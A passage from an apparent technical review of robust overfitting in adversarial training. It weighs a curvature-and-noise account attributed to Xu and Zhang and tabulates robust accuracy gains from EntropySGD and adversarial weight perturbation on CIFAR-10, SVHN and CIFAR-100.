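where ν is the variance of the gradient noise, κ is the momentum setting, and r is λ as a share of the stability limit. Cutting η by ten reduces this cost about tenfold, which matches the brief improvement in test accuracy after a cut. Later, λ and ν grow and the cost rises again.

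Curvature matters less in the formula than in their account, and has a large effect only near the limit. If λ quadruples from 5% to 20% of the limit, the formula's value rises by only 19%, whereas doubling ν doubles it. The results for different batch sizes also fit their account poorly, because larger batches reduced the noise but made the late decline worse. Xu and Zhang attribute that to another term in their bound, which penalises weights that vary too little. If the dominant term changes from one experiment to the next, the account is hard to test.

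Experiments that smooth the loss in the weights provide more direct evidence. EntropySGD replaces the loss at each set of weights with a kind of average over nearby weights, and *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* proves that this removes kinks. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a small worst-case change to the weights during training, which favours flat regions of the loss. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs, under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 and PGD-20 for the other datasets.

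| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | With EntropySGD | With AWP | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 51.9% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.66% | 28.69% | 30.95% | 30.9% |

All of these runs used early stopping, so the gains are in addition to those from early stopping itself. The paper chose the stopping point using test accuracy, which makes every figure slightly optimistic. On CIFAR-10, EntropySGD lowered robust accuracy on the training images and raised it on the test images, as expected of a regulariser.

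It is less clear that smoothness itself reduces overfitting. Xu and Zhang found that AWP kept the eigenvalues low but left a higher training loss. A network that fits its training images less closely is less able to overfit, whatever the shape of its loss.
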